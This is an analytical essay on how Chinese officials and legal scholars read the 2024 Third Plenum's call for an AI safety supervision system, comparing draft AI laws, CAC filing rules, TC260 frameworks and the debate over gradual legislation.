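# How Chinese legal scholars read the 2024 Third Plenum's call for an AI safety supervision system

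## What the Third Plenum decided about AI and how officials explained it

The Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party adopted the Third Plenum decision on 18 July 2024 and published it on 21 July. The decision sets out some 300 reforms to be completed by 2029. One clause, twelve characters long in Chinese, calls for a system to supervise the safety of artificial intelligence. The Committee did not specify who should supervise, with what powers or under what law. Officials have since explained the clause in general terms, and Chinese legal scholars have proposed their own designs for the missing parts.

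### A Party decision and its route into law

The Central Committee leads the Party between congresses, which are held every five years, and meets in numbered sessions called plenums. Party leaders have often used the third plenum for economic reform, as in 1978, when it began the policy of Reform and Opening Up. In *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, a digest for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise describes the 2024 text as abstract and aspirational, setting out priorities rather than specific targets or policies.

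A Party decision is not law, so a regulator cannot fine a company for breaching it. The National People's Congress (NPC), China's national legislature, and its Standing Committee pass laws, and the State Council, the central government, issues administrative regulations. The decision still binds the officials who run the state, because most of them are Party members and the leading ones sit in Party groups inside their own institutions. NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* reports that the Standing Committee's Party group met the day after the plenum to study the decision, hailed it as a "programmatic document" and called on the legislature's staff to advance the tasks in it.

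The decision makes some of those tasks explicit by listing seven laws for the legislature to write or amend, or at least begin deliberating, by 2029. Their subjects include private business, finance, ethnic relations, the environment and corruption, but none is an AI law. For everything else, the legislature can choose among several methods, which Shen Chunyao, the director of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, described at a press conference after the plenum. Where reform needs a law, the legislature should pass one promptly. Where practical experience is still thin, it can authorise trials. It can also amend several laws in one package or, for changes that have to come in steps, adopt a short decision first and legislate afterwards.

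For most of the unlisted reforms, NPC Observer expects the legislature either to pass general provisions and let other state organs fill in the details, or to leave all the work to those organs. If that holds for AI, ministry rules could satisfy the clause just as a statute could.

### The clause and its neighbours

The clause is the second half of a sentence that begins with cybersecurity:

> 加强网络安全体制建设，建立人工智能安全监管制度。

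In the official English version of its *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (2024), the CCP Central Committee promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, translates this more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The Chinese noun has no plural form, so the grammar doesn't show whether the Committee meant one system, as in Sheehan's translation, or several, as in the official one.

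The sentence closes paragraph 51, on public security governance, in the part of the decision on national security. The paragraph first covers emergency command, disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and biological risks. Sheehan infers from these topics that the Committee was thinking of large-scale threats to the public, comparable to natural and industrial disasters or public health emergencies. He is more confident that it was not referring to AI-generated content, because the decision deals with that elsewhere.

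That other passage is in the part on culture, in paragraph 40, which covers the governance of cyberspace. In it the Committee promised to "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence". The surrounding sentences are about the management of online content, public opinion and the protection of minors. The decision mentions AI twice more, both times as something to promote. It lists AI as a strategic industry alongside aerospace, biomedicine and quantum technology, and as a subject for international cooperation under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas investment and partnership.

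The two regulatory passages also use different verbs. The Committee wrote 完善 (to improve something that exists) for generative AI and 建立 (to establish) for AI safety. Xi Jinping reportedly told the drafters to leave out measures that the central authorities were already carrying out. This is weak evidence, because NPC Observer found that the drafters did not always comply, but it is consistent with the choice of 建立. The Committee seems not to have regarded the existing rules on generative AI as the safety system it was asking for.

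### One Chinese word for safety and security

Much of the foreign interest in the clause concerned the word anquan (安全), which covers both "safety" (freedom from accidents and harm) and "security" (protection against threats, including threats to the state). The official translation of paragraph 51 uses "safety" for AI, as it does for food and drugs, but "security" for computer networks and both terms for biological risks ("biosafety and biosecurity").

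Foreign readers noticed the wording because Party leaders had usually seemed to use anquan to mean "security" rather than "safety". For years, Sheehan writes, they had repeated that AI must be anquan, reliable and controllable, in contexts that pointed to national security and sovereign control over the technology. China's first rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes also required anquan evaluations, but their purpose was to stop politically sensitive content and infringements of citizens' rights. In English, "AI safety" had become the usual name for concern about catastrophic risks from very capable systems. When the decision appeared, Sheehan wrote in a thread that Bit Wise quotes that the wording was the clearest indication so far that such concerns had reached the top leadership.

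In his article a month later, he is more guarded and concludes that it remains unclear which risks the leaders have in mind. That caution is justified, because officials in Beijing work from the Chinese text and are not bound by a translator's choice of word. The clause's position is better evidence than its translation, but it still allows two readings, because the clause is in a paragraph about disasters and food poisoning within a part about national security.

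### How officials read the clause

The closest thing to an authorised commentary is a study guide for Party members, *党的二十届三中全会《决定》学习辅导百问* ("100 Questions for Study and Guidance"). Two publishing houses under the Party's propaganda and organisation departments compiled it, and Interpret: China has published excerpts in Chinese and English. Question 97 is about why China needs to establish an AI safety supervision system. The English translation uses "AI safety" in the question and "AI security" in the answer for the same Chinese phrase.

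The compilers give three reasons. First, AI is advancing quickly and may upset employment, law, social ethics, privacy and international relations, so the state should prevent harm in advance. Second, good economic development requires supervision, and China should learn from past cases of "development first, governance later" and "abandon the pursuit of extensive growth at the expense of safety". Third, a country that wants to lead in global AI governance needs its own system. They cite American safety standards, the European Union's regulation and the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in 2023.

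The guide suggests what supervisors would do in only one sentence, which says they should assess the loopholes and blind spots of each "disruptive innovation" and deal with them promptly. Taken literally, this mandate goes well beyond checking chatbots, but the compilers name no agency or procedure for carrying it out. As Sheehan points out, they also don't explicitly mention the catastrophic risks of advanced systems. A later opinion article in *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, came closer to doing so by calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and into keeping general-purpose large models controllable.

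The first regulator to comment at length was Zhuang Rongwen, director of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which leads the supervision of public generative AI services. He spoke to the state news agency Xinhua on 12 August 2024. Xinhua's English report, *China sees dynamic generative AI services with 190 models in use* (2024), includes the plenum's passage on generative AI from paragraph 40 alongside his remarks, but not the safety clause. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, he planned standards for safety testing and emergency response, and measures against misuse such as leaks of personal information, fabricated information and violations of intellectual property.

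Zhuang also promised to simplify the approval of large models and lower companies' compliance costs. He said the CAC would improve legislation together with other regulators and combine government regulation with industry self-discipline, self-regulation by companies and public supervision. These are plans for running the CAC's existing system better, and emergency response is the only one that recalls paragraph 51. The kinds of misuse he listed harm individuals and the information environment, and are very different from industrial disasters and epidemics.

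The standards committee TC260, which drafts China's national cybersecurity standards, took a broader view of the risks. On 9 September 2024 it published an AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document without the force of law. The framework sorts risks into those inherent in the technology (models and algorithms, data, systems) and those that arise in use (in cyberspace, in the physical world, in people's thinking and in ethics). It includes the risks that AI could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and that it might one day become uncontrollable. AI Safety in China noted that the technical countermeasures were mostly not aimed at these extreme risks. The committee did call for research on explaining how models work and for sharing information about safety incidents.

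The committee has revised the document every September since. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the 2025 version refined the classification and added principles for grading risks. The third version came out on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee prepared it with research institutes and companies, under the CAC's guidance. It presents the series as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023.

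TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives loss of control much more prominence than the previous version did. It lists preventing loss of control among its governing principles, and it includes a section on regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings for trying out new technology) and an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. In the preface, the committee observes that AI already shows signs of recursively improving itself, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. The framework still calls innovation and development the first priority. It shows that by 2026 a body working under the CAC used anquan for the kind of risk that foreign readers had hoped to find in the plenum clause, but it cannot show that the Central Committee meant this in 2024.

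In May 2025 the State Council's information office published a white paper on national security that calls for AI oversight systems and faster AI legislation. The plenum clause did not mention legislation. The white paper thus gave official support to the idea that the supervision system needs new law, but it did not settle whether this should be one comprehensive statute or several narrower instruments.

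### The supervision that already existed

When the Central Committee called for a supervision system, China already had one for generative AI services open to the public. Its basis is a set of interim measures that the CAC and six other authorities issued in July 2023 and that took effect that August. China Daily's *Rise of AI presents dual challenges on security front* (2024) gives their aims as safeguarding national security, protecting people's legitimate rights and interests, and promoting the technology. Their central instrument is filing (备案), a registration with a safety assessment that a provider must complete before launch. It works in four steps:

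1. The provider establishes whether the duty applies. It covers generative services for the public in mainland China that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Research and development that a company keeps to itself falls outside the measures.
2. The provider assesses the safety of its service, checking both the training data and the model's answers.
3. It submits the results to the CAC's office in its province, which examines them.
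4. The provincial office passes the application to the national CAC. If the CAC approves it, the service receives a filing number and a place on a public list.

The word filing suggests a mere notification, but for companies the procedure works much like a licence.

TC260 wrote the detailed criteria for the assessment in February 2024, and in them anquan mostly means the safety of content. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) summarises the criteria as requirements on training data and models, with an emphasis on preventing illegal content and on accurate, reliable answers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the document, counts more than 30 named risks. Some of these, such as algorithmic bias, the disclosure of personal information and copyright infringement, would be familiar to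 regulators in many countries. Others, such as how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history, come from Chinese censorship.

More than 190 services had registered under the system by Zhuang's interview in August 2024. The CAC counted 238 filings in all of 2024, bringing the total to 302 by the end of the year, so fewer than 70 dated from before 2024. Zhuang said these services had more than 600 million registered users, a figure that must count many people several times. *China bolsters governance as AI usage, popularity rise* (Cao, 2025) reports an official estimate that 515 million people were using generative AI in June 2025, 266 million more than in December 2024, which implies about 249 million users at the end of 2024.

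The limits of filing matter more to paragraph 51 than the number of filings. Filing checks a product before its public launch, so it does not cover a powerful model that a developer uses only in its own laboratory. The 2023 measures also do not cover AI that generates no content, such as software that steers a vehicle or controls a machine.

### What the clause left to scholars

A scholar who wants to turn the clause into an institution first has to decide which risks it should cover. The disasters in paragraph 51, the content risks in the filing procedure and the loss of control in the TC260 framework would each require different expertise and tests. Any single agency would struggle to supervise a range of risks as broad as the study guide's, which includes employment and international relations.

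The choice of regulator is also undecided. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the experience and procedures, but it is an internet regulator, and the Central Committee put the AI safety clause outside the paragraph on cyberspace. Sheehan reported in August 2024 that several parts of the Chinese state were competing for leadership on AI. He also reported rumours of a proposal for an AI safety institute like those in Britain and the United States, which test advanced models.

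The powers a supervisory body needs depend partly on the answers to both questions. A body that publishes voluntary guidance needs hardly any, but one that must find and close the loopholes of each disruptive innovation would need access to models before their release, and probably the authority to block it.

Scholars have disagreed most openly about which legal form to use. Every method on Shen's list remains available, from trial authorisations and package amendments to a comprehensive AI law (a single national statute on AI). The legislative plans of 2023 to 2025 and the government's statements on legislation in 2026 are both relevant to that choice.

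## The supervisory institutions that scholars proposed

Chinese scholars have proposed ways to fill the gaps in the plenum clause, in widely varying detail. Some specify a regulator and its powers, as well as what brings a company under supervision and who is responsible for failures. The most detailed designs are two unofficial draft laws, both of which first appeared before the plenum. Few of the scholars mention the clause itself, though two researchers in industrial economics wrote an article about it and two legal scholars quote it in their conclusion.

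### A plan that starts from the clause

Zhang Qizi and Li Wei (2025) took the title of *我国建立人工智能安全监管制度的必要性及现实路径* ("Establishing an AI safety supervision system in China: necessity and practical paths") from the Central Committee's phrase. The journal of Beijing Normal University published the article in January 2025 in a column on studying the plenum. Both authors work at the Institute of Industrial Economics of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research academy, rather than at a law school, and their background shows in their reasons for supervision. They want it to deal with AI's risks and modernise government, but also to serve as a first step that removes institutional constraints and releases new sources of growth.

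Their system has four parts. The first is its orientation, which is that supervision should be "responsible" and serve the development of human society. The second is its mechanisms, which are administrative regulation, market governance and community governance, with administrative regulation in the lead. Scholars of public administration generally use these terms for coordination by command, by prices and contracts, and by a group's shared norms. The third is its architecture, in which regulators coordinate and combine their forces. The fourth is its tools, which range from binding laws to policies and standards that offer only guidance.

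Zhang and Li also call for a "1+N" governance system. In Chinese policy writing, this usually means one general document with several specific ones beneath it, which could be a statute with ministry rules or a State Council plan with technical standards. Their abstract names no lead agency and includes no liability rule, and it lists the scope of supervision, the technical requirements and the bottom-line principles as things China still has to define. Zhang and Li therefore explain what kind of state activity supervision should be, but leave most of the practical questions to others.

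### A national authority above sector regulators

Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法* ("AI Legislation"), come closer to a working institution. Both are at Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications, and they compare China's rules with the European Union's AI Act. They find five faults at home:

- Lawmakers have not settled how to balance development against safety.
- They have not chosen between one statute and scattered rules.
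- At least five bodies share the supervision: the market regulator, the CAC, the ministries for industry and for science, and the police. The authors use a Chinese idiom for this, nine dragons managing the water. Agencies compete for the same powers and pass difficult cases to each other.
- The existing rules grade algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI separately and without proper standards, so the grading easily becomes a formality.
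- The rules stop at the border, and a foreign company that processes Chinese citizens' data on servers abroad may escape them.

Xu and Zhang propose a national AI authority in the central government to replace the current system, in which many agencies share supervision. The authority would coordinate safety supervision and give general direction, and each industry's regulators would write detailed rules for their own field. Xu and Zhang assign this industry-level work to local governments, but they do not explain how a local regulator would supervise a model used nationwide.

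Supervision would depend on how AI is used. Regulators would set an application's risk level based on how many people it reaches, how mature the technology is, how likely and how widespread an accident would be, and which rights it could harm. Self-driving cars might start as high-risk and move to low-risk as the technology and the roads improve. Personalised recommendations on Douyin, a video app, or Taobao, a shopping site, would not count as forbidden manipulation, but signing consumers up for a subscription or renewing one without their consent would.

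Before release, companies could test systems in regulatory sandboxes, beginning in industries where AI is already mature. The national authority would also set safety standards that become stricter as models become more capable. These standards matter more for general-purpose models, which are hard to grade by use because nobody knows all their uses at release. Xu and Zhang say little about who pays for harm. They suggest lenient treatment for companies with good compliance programmes, and outside auditors to keep companies from bending the rules in their own favour.

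Xu and Zhang also warn lawmakers against "pan-securitisation" (泛安全化), or treating everything as a security matter. They argue that strict rules do the EU less harm because it mostly imports AI, while China is trying to catch up with the United States and would hold back its own companies. The warning is striking because their article cites a clause from the national security part of the Third Plenum decision, and the Party press has not followed it. An essay in *People's Daily* in June 2026, *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* ("Safeguarding high-quality AI development with high-level security"), calls AI a key variable in national security. Xu and Zhang do accept that no innovation may compromise a minimum level of national security. Their argument about competition is strong for shopping apps and office software, but weaker for the large-scale accidents that paragraph 51 of the decision brings to mind,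 because those would hurt China whether or not it led in AI.

### Two draft laws compared

Two groups of scholars wrote their proposed supervision systems as draft laws. Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun and colleagues published *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), known as the Scholars' Draft, on 16 March 2024. Zhang, who led the group, teaches at China University of Political Science and Law. A group under Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote the other text, the Model Law, whose first version came out in August 2023. The table uses the article numbers of this first version, which DigiChina translated into English as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023).

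| | Scholars' Draft (2024) | Model Law 1.0 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Competent authority | Existing departments, each in its own field, under a national coordination mechanism (Arts. 58–60) | A National AI Office, with which other departments cooperate (Art. 12) |
| Trigger for strict rules | "Critical AI": AI in critical information infrastructure, AI that strongly affects life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain size and scale of use (Art. 50) | Inclusion in a "negative list" that the authority draws up and updates (Art. 23) |
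| Licensing | Only where other laws or regulations demand a licence (Art. 49) | A permit before anyone develops or provides listed AI (Arts. 24–27) |
| Registration | Critical AI, within 7 working days of an official notice (Art. 53) | Unlisted AI, within 10 working days of providing the service (Art. 44) |
| Duties for high-risk AI | A safety unit, a named responsible person, a yearly risk assessment and an emergency plan (Arts. 52–56) | Technical documentation, quality management, and the means for people to intervene at any time (Arts. 42, 50) |
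| Powers after release | Spot checks, testing, inspections and seizure of equipment (Arts. 62, 65) | Summoning companies, requiring audits, and suspending activities or permits (Arts. 28, 54) |
| Highest fine for companies | RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover (Art. 82) | RMB 50 million or 4% of the previous year's revenue (Art. 61) |

The drafts set almost the same fines (RMB 50 million was about $7 million in 2024) but differ much more in when the state intervenes. Under the Model Law, a company that wants to develop anything on the negative list needs a permit first. It must be a legal person established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge, and it must show that it has qualified staff, safety controls and an emergency plan. The authority checks the papers within 10 working days and then has 45 days to decide, with a possible extension of 10. Because the permit covers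 research and development, it would apply even to a powerful model that is never released, which the CAC's filing does not.

For products not on the list, the Model Law drafted by Zhou Hui's group is more lenient than the current rules. A provider would have to test its product before launch but could file the paperwork afterwards, whereas a public chatbot today needs its filing number first. The Model Law's strictness would therefore depend almost entirely on what the authority put on the list.

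Under the Scholars' Draft, all developers and providers assess the risks of their own products before release. The authorities then identify critical AI and notify the provider, which then registers it. The heavier duties apply only once a system has been identified as critical, so in practice the state might act only when it is already in use. Article 77 sets a separate rule for general-purpose AI. Developers must keep it safe through "value alignment" (techniques for making a system act on human values) and other technical means, assess it regularly, and report the results to the authorities. This provision comes closest in the draft to addressing concern about advanced models as such.

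However, Article 95 weakens it by excluding AI research and free and open-source AI, to which the law would not apply. A company could describe an unreleased model as research. A large model that its developer gives away, as DeepSeek does, might also be exempt, however capable it is.

Both groups assign supervision and promotion of the AI industry to the same institution. The Model Law makes its National AI Office responsible for both developing and managing AI, and the Scholars' Draft gives its coordination mechanism the same two tasks. An office that has to deliver growth may hesitate to suspend a leading company's permit. Zhou Hui's group did add one outside check by requiring developers of foundation models to set up an independent body, made up mainly of external members, to supervise their work.

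The Scholars' Draft makes an ordinary provider liable for harm if it failed to fulfil its duties under the law. A provider of critical AI is liable unless it can prove that it was not at fault, so victims don't have to work out what went wrong inside a complex system. In serious cases, courts could also award punitive damages against anyone who knew of a significant safety risk and did nothing. For any type of AI, the Model Law holds a developer or provider liable if it neglected its duties and harmed someone's personal rights, unless it proves that it was not at fault. Both texts allow lighter punishment for companies with effective compliance systems and provide for sanctions against officials who neglect their supervisory duties.

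Before the plenum, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (April 2024) combined licensing and registration around a negative list. Zhou, Cao and colleagues kept this basic structure in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (2025). Its main addition for safety is Article 70, on whistleblowers. AI Safety in China reports that the article protects people who report potential major harms, security risks or violations such as deliberately distorting safety assessments. Companies would need internal reporting systems, central government departments would open their own reporting channels, and anyone who retaliated would face penalties.

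This addition repairs a weakness in both drafts, which rely heavily on assessments that companies conduct or commission themselves. An inspector reading a report is unlikely to notice an omitted test, but an employee may know about it. The Scholars' Draft lets the authorities accept complaints but has no comparable protection for the people who make them.

Zhou Hui's group presented version 3.0 of its draft on 29 March 2025 at a forum of the China Law Society's research association for network and information law. The society is the official national organisation of the legal profession and legal scholars, so the forum gave the draft a respectable platform, but it did not make the draft an official bill. *智能向善的新解法*, Yang Xingfang's (2025) *Legal Daily* report on the launch, does not connect the draft with the plenum clause.

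### Proposals in the Party press

Writers in Party newspapers and journals have usually discussed principles, but some have proposed institutions. In February 2025, Lu Chuanying, a scholar of international relations at Tongji University, wrote about AI and national security in *People's Tribune*, a journal under *People's Daily*. According to AI Safety in China, he argued that existential risks from AI belong on the national security agenda. He proposed an institution to coordinate safety work between government, industry and research bodies, and mentioned the American AI Safety Institute as a possible model. The institution would gather knowledge about dangerous capabilities, which the regulators in the other designs would need, but it would not by itself have the power to stop a release.

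Two essays from September 2026 start from the law already in force. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and added an article on AI. Zou Xuegeng (2026), an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, discussed it in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* ("Safeguarding the healthy development of AI through the rule of law in cybersecurity"), published in *Guangming Daily*, a Party newspaper for intellectuals. In Cowhig's (2026) English version, *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, Article 20 provides that the state "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision".

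The Chinese term for "security supervision" here is 安全监管, the same four characters as in the plenum clause. Zou does not mention the clause, but its key term now appears in a national statute. A cybersecurity statute is also a fitting place for it, since the Central Committee had put AI safety and cybersecurity in the same sentence. In the *Legal Daily* essay *统筹发展和安全 立法积极回应技术变革*, Fang Yu (2026) goes further and says the article marks out the legal boundaries of AI governance. This overstates the article's reach, because the paragraph that Zou quotes sets tasks for the state but names no agency, sets out no procedure and places no duty on companies. The higher fines that Zou welcomes, up to RMB 10 million for companies, apply to breaches of cybersecurity duties with especially serious consequences, and a model can be dangerous without any such breach.

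Zou's own design is gradual. Existing regulators keep their powers, ministries refine their rules, courts develop the law case by case, and the legislature amends statutes once there is enough experience. For liability, he relies on an opinion that the Supreme People's Court published on 7 September 2026. Under that opinion, courts will generally hold someone liable for harm from AI only if that person was at fault, unless a law provides otherwise. They will consider the setting, the system's degree of autonomy and its technical transparency. A provider of generative AI is liable if its system produces content that violates someone's reputation or privacy and the provider fails to act promptly after being notified. Under the ordinary fault rule, the victim must prove fault, so the rule is easier on companies than the Scholars' Draft would be for critical AI. The legislature could still shift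 the burden of proof, because the opinion allows other laws to set exceptions.

### Common ground and disputes

These authors agree that the state should lead, with help from companies, professional bodies and the public. They also agree that riskier systems should get stricter treatment, and that regulators should revise the categories as the technology changes. Xu and Zhang propose supervised trials in which companies can experiment with some relief from penalties, and both draft laws include similar proposals. In *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (2025), of Peking University's law school, contrast the "partner-type" supervision they see in China and Britain with paternalistic control in the EU and a night-watchman state in the US.

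Official policy has moved towards some of the same tools. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI and called for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. Both draft laws already had provisions on all three.

The scholars disagree about supervisory power. Xu and Zhang, like the Model Law, call for a national AI authority, while the Scholars' Draft and Zou leave supervision with existing departments. Of these designs, only the Model Law has a general system of permits before development begins. In *人工智能法* ("The AI Law"), a 2024 symposium by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues that included drafters from both groups, the journal's editors noted that the aims, structure and specific rules of such a law remained in dispute.

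Flexible grading may leave companies unsure what their duties are, a problem its supporters seldom discuss. A carmaker making a ten-year investment needs to know whether its system will count as high-risk in year five. Xu and Zhang criticise the EU's categories because officials can interpret them in different ways, but their own list of factors leaves at least as much room for interpretation. The Scholars' Draft promises a threshold for large models but gives no number. Businesses have noticed this uncertainty. *法治护航智能向善 全球共绘AI治理新图景* (Li Zhuoning, 2026) reports that John Higgins, who chairs an international AI governance association, asked for clear and enforceable rules at a legal forum in Wuzhen in November 2026. At the same forum, Yu Jihong, the president of Beijing Normal University, called for grading that adjusts over time, but also for new rules on who is responsible for the decisions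 of autonomous agents.

Flexible grading and certainty are compatible if companies learn of a change before it binds them. The draft laws partly provide for this. Under the Scholars' Draft, a provider's duty to register begins with an official notice, so it does not have to guess its own status. The Model Law is the most predictable of the designs because it has a published list and fixed deadlines for decisions, but it also imposes the strictest controls. Zou's case-by-case approach offers the least certainty in advance. He accepts that courts still have to work out what "degree of autonomy" and "technical transparency" mean, and until they have decided enough cases, a company can only estimate its liability.

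## The case for narrower rules first and a general law later

Many Chinese legal scholars share Zou's preference for working out rules in practice before writing them into statute. They want ministries, courts and cities to deal with particular problems first, and the legislature to turn what works into a general law later. The editors of the 2024 symposium on the AI Law wrote that speeding up AI legislation had become the mainstream academic view. Two years later, *Procuratorate Daily*, the prosecution service's newspaper, reported in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) that scholars had reached a preliminary consensus against expecting one all-embracing law in a single step. The two reports are compatible because scholars mostly disagree about the order in which to make the rules. Most of the scholars who favor this gradual approach write about AI legislation as a whole, not about the plenum clause.

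### Four reasons to wait

Gradualists argue, first, that AI is too varied for one statute. Self-driving cars and companion chatbots fail in such different ways that a law covering both would have to be vague. Zhi Zhenfeng, of the Institute of Law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told *Legal Daily* in July 2026 that rules for separate fields are more precise, while a law that tries to cover everything may end up containing only empty principles. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, also objects to treating AI as uniform.

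This reasoning suits single-purpose products better than general-purpose models. Zhang Linghan, who led the work on the Scholars' Draft and has become the best-known gradualist, concedes this in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), which describes generative systems as foundational tools whose risks may arise unpredictably in many settings. A transport regulator and a health regulator could each check uses of a model in their own sectors without either examining the model itself.

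Statutes are also slow. A May 2026 article on Fudan University's website warns that a hurried law may fail to keep pace with AI and have little effect, and notes that the EU moved in 2025 to relax its rules on training data. Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, calls perfect rules at an early stage "unrealistic and potentially stifling" in China Services Info's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*.

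If the legislature had enacted the Scholars' Draft of March 2024, Zhang, its lead author, would herself have wanted to change it within about a year. The draft exempted free and open-source AI. In May 2025, according to AI Safety in China, she and He Jiaxin proposed strict conditions for such exemptions. The model would have to be non-profit and free of backdoors, and its developers would have to publish risk assessments and fix weaknesses that users report.

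But the rapid development of AI is also a reason not to wait. Several experts raised the Collingridge dilemma in *Procuratorate Daily*. Regulators can easily steer a technology while it is young but cannot foresee its risks, and by the time they understand the risks, the technology is very hard to steer. A short law that only named a supervisor and gave it access to models would also go out of date more slowly than a detailed one, because it would not need rewriting for every new model.

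The third reason is that new duties can be added to existing laws. Zhi treats the Civil Code and the Criminal Law as a general framework, with the statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information beneath them and ministry rules on algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI below those. *Legal Daily* interviewed Zhi with Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University Law School, who says regulators can reuse the tools they developed for social media, online games and e-commerce. *论我国人工智能立法的定位* (2024) ("On the positioning of AI legislation in China") recommends amending many branches of law in small, quick steps, because a one-size-fits-all law might do irreversible harm.

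The difficulty with the 2023 measures on generative AI is their legal rank. Zeng Lin, a lawyer, told *Procuratorate Daily* that they are only ministry rules. A court may draw on them when deciding how much care a provider owed, but they are not a direct legal basis for ruling on copyright. The CAC can therefore tell developers not to infringe copyright when they train a model, but it cannot settle whether training infringes.

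Finally, pilots and court cases are supposed to supply the content of the later general law. Zhi wants judgments, local laws and trial legislation to give the national legislature enough samples to work from. The magazine *Outlook*, in *AI立法地方探路* (2026), describes local AI laws as scouting the way for more forward-looking rules on AI safety supervision. This approach makes good sense for vehicles, since a city can authorise a trial and count the crashes. It is much less suited to disasters of the kind in paragraph 51 of the Third Plenum decision, because courts can rule only after an accident has happened, which is too late if the accident is large enough.

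### From a draft AI Law to "legislative work"

Zhang Linghan came to put the general law last, but before the plenum she wanted it first. In a 2024 law journal article, *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What kind of AI Law does China need?"), she called for a statute in the style of general provisions (总则式), which sets out common rules and leaves the details to other texts. She wrote that the law should aim to promote development, put people at the centre of its design, and set up supervision suited to China's practice and stage of development. She already wanted lawmakers to improve that supervision step by step.

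At the time, the government seemed to be preparing such a statute. Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) reported that the State Council's 2023 legislative plan included a draft AI law. The 2024 plan listed the draft again, among the bills still being prepared for the NPC Standing Committee.

On 11 July 2024, a week before the Central Committee adopted its decision, Wang Hongyu told the China Internet Rule of Law Conference in Beijing that there was no need to exaggerate the risks of AI's early stages, and that pursuing safety too far could make China less competitive. He cited Britain's "Red Flag Act" of 1865 and its effect on carmaking as a warning that early regulation can harm an industry. Wang directs the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, which is part of the national legislature's Standing Committee. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter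 on Chinese technology policy, treats his speech as the commission's own view.

Wang proposed starting by interpreting existing law, for example on whether developers may use copyrighted material to train models. Local governments or the State Council could legislate for particular settings under special authorisation, as they had for connected vehicles. Where an industry urgently needed rules, the legislature could amend existing laws or pass "small, fast and nimble" new ones. A general AI law would cover only common and fundamental questions, because risk grades, qualifications and liability differ between settings.

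Wang also called failure to develop "the greatest insecurity" (不发展就是最大的不安全), which extends anquan to cover falling behind other countries. On that reading, a strict supervisor could itself threaten anquan. Wang spoke before the decision came out, so he was not commenting on the clause, but his speech shows how the legislature's staff were thinking when the clause reached them.

The State Council dropped the draft AI law from its *国务院2025年度立法工作计划* (2025) ("2025 legislative work plan"). None of the 16 bills listed for submission to the Standing Committee, or the other 25 in preparation, is an AI law. The plan mentions AI in one sentence, a promise to "advance legislative work for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", and assigns no ministry to draft AI legislation. That sentence is in the paragraph on science, education and culture, even though the plenum had put AI safety under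 national security, which has its own paragraph in the plan. The legislature's 2025 plan repeated its 2024 wording about "legislative projects" on AI's healthy development.

To many readers this looked like a retreat. Zhang disagreed in two essays in *People's Daily* and *Legal Daily*, which AI Safety in China summarises. Legislative plans are not rigid blueprints, she argued, and the new wording pointed to a strategy for the whole legal system in place of a rush towards one statute. She described three steps:

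1. Lawmakers build AI into revisions that are already under way. Her example is the Road Traffic Safety Law, which could deal with assisted driving.
2. Regulators pass "small, fast, and targeted" rules for particular problems.
3. The legislature eventually works towards comprehensive legislation.

The plan gave some support to the first step. Its 16 bills included a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, with the Ministry of Public Security as drafter, and MLex's *China's State Council unveils its 2025 legislative agenda* (2025) notes that the revision would include provisions on intelligent driving. Her steps also closely resemble Wang's order of work from the previous summer, so she was probably describing a real official preference and not just trying to make the loss of the draft law sound better. Still, one vague sentence in a plan is equally consistent with ministries failing to agree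 on a bill.

Later events partly support her reading. The State Council's plan for 2026 promised to "accelerate comprehensive legislation for the sound development of AI", which the South China Morning Post called the most detailed official wording on AI legislation so far. After Wang's speech, Geopolitechs predicted that China would not enact an AI law for at least two or three years. That forecast has held. When the government announced in November 2026 that it would speed up a basic, comprehensive law, Caixin noted that China still had no national AI statute.

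### What small rules can do

Zhang's 2026 essay describes how the second step works in practice. China regulated recommendation algorithms in March 2022, deepfakes later that year, generative AI in 2023, the labelling of AI-generated content in 2025 and human-like companions in 2026. Each new set of rules reused parts of the earlier ones. For instance, the deepfake rules introduced a duty to label synthetic content, and the 2025 measures expanded it into a full system of visible labels and hidden metadata.

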